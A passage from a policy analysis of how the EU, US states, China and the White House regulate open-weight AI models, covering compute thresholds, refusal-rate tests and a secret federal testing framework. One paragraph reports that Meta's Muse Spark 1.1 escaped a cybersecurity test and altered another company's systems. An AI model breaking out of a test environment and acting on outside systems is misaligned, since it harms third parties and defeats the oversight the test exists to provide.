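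The laws also count computation used for reinforcement learning, which would raise these totals, so the estimates can't settle a close case. But they suggest that many of the best-known open-weight models fall outside the state laws, including models from companies that the laws cover because of other products. For example, OpenAI has to follow SB 53 for its largest closed models, but gpt-oss is probably too small to count as a frontier model. A law that uses computation as a proxy for danger will miss capable models that took little computation to train.

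The revenue threshold exempts more developers. Alibaba, Google and Meta are far above $500 million, but university projects, non-profits and young companies may be below it. Enforcement against Chinese companies is also difficult, because a state attorney general has little leverage over a developer with no staff or assets in the United States.

### China

China's main rules are the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Özcan and colleagues write that the measures apply to both open and closed models but deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on the particular dangers of advanced AI.

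The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. For the assessment, a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse and at most 5% of a sample of harmless questions. Few other governments set numerical limits like these. But the limits apply to a model with its safeguards in place, and much of the material it must refuse is political.

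A company that only publishes weights, without offering a service to the Chinese public, may fall outside the measures, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot also run such services. The authorities publish lists of approved services but not the test results, so a foreign user who downloads the weights learns little from the approval.

China also has an AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, which offers guidance alongside the binding rules. Version 2.0, from September 2025, warned that flaws in open models can spread to the products that others build on them.

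| Rules | Who has to comply | What they have to show | Who receives it | Which open-weight developers escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Training summary and copyright policy; tests and risk reduction for systemic risk | The public gets the summary, the AI Office most of the rest | Below systemic risk, open-source providers escape the documentation duties |
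| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, model reports, incidents within 15 days | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | Those below the computation threshold; those below the revenue threshold have lighter duties |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mainly large frontier developers, with a similar threshold | Safety framework, incidents within 72 hours | The public and a state office | Much the same as in California |
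| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Safety framework, incidents within 72 hours, annual outside audit from 2028 | The public, the state emergency agency and the attorney general | Much the same; only large developers need the audit |
| China's Interim Measures | Providers of services to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and algorithm filing for many services | The authorities | Possibly those that publish weights without running a service |

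Illinois requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

### The American exemption for open weights

The federal government relies on voluntary testing. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a framework under which developers could give the government early access to their strongest models. Officials presented the framework to companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and says that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. The government can review a covered model for up to 30 days before its release.

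Officials have not published the White House's AI framework, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold for covered models is classified. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that even companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

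The exemption soon looked temporary. On 5 August, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told companies they might add open models later. A week later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level abilities. But the framework was still secret on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News), and no public text confirms the change.

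Supporters of the exemption argue that it helps smaller companies compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than competition from Chinese models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). In the same article, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said that a voluntary scheme was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. Chinese companies do have less reason to seek Washington's goodwill, but cooperation is possible, since Kimi K3 went through American and British government tests before Moonshot released its weights.

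The exemption could also hurt the companies it is meant to help. Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models because the government has reviewed them.

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) cites as an example Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that escaped a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to exempt the newer model from the same tests for that reason.

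Opponents reply that testing is pointless if users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove them from closed models, for instance through fine-tuning. This answer is weak because the developer of a closed model can still cut off access. A better answer is that reviewers can run worst-case tests. The 30 days before release would also matter more for an open-weight model, because that is the last chance to keep it private.

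A review can have consequences only if someone can stop a dangerous model. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that an American ban on published weights would stop only law-abiding users, while others would download the model abroad. MacCarthy responds that a ban would apply to Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, so the model would be harder for most people to get and run. That is plausible for very large models but less so for one that fits on a single graphics processor. MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach foreign companies, and proposes cooperating with China on narrow risks such as biological weapons.

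Congress could replace the voluntary scheme with a law. The frontier-model rules in a draft called the Great American AI Act closely follow the three state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrows the override. A separate proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight in a civilian agency. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, including one that would require outside audits, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.
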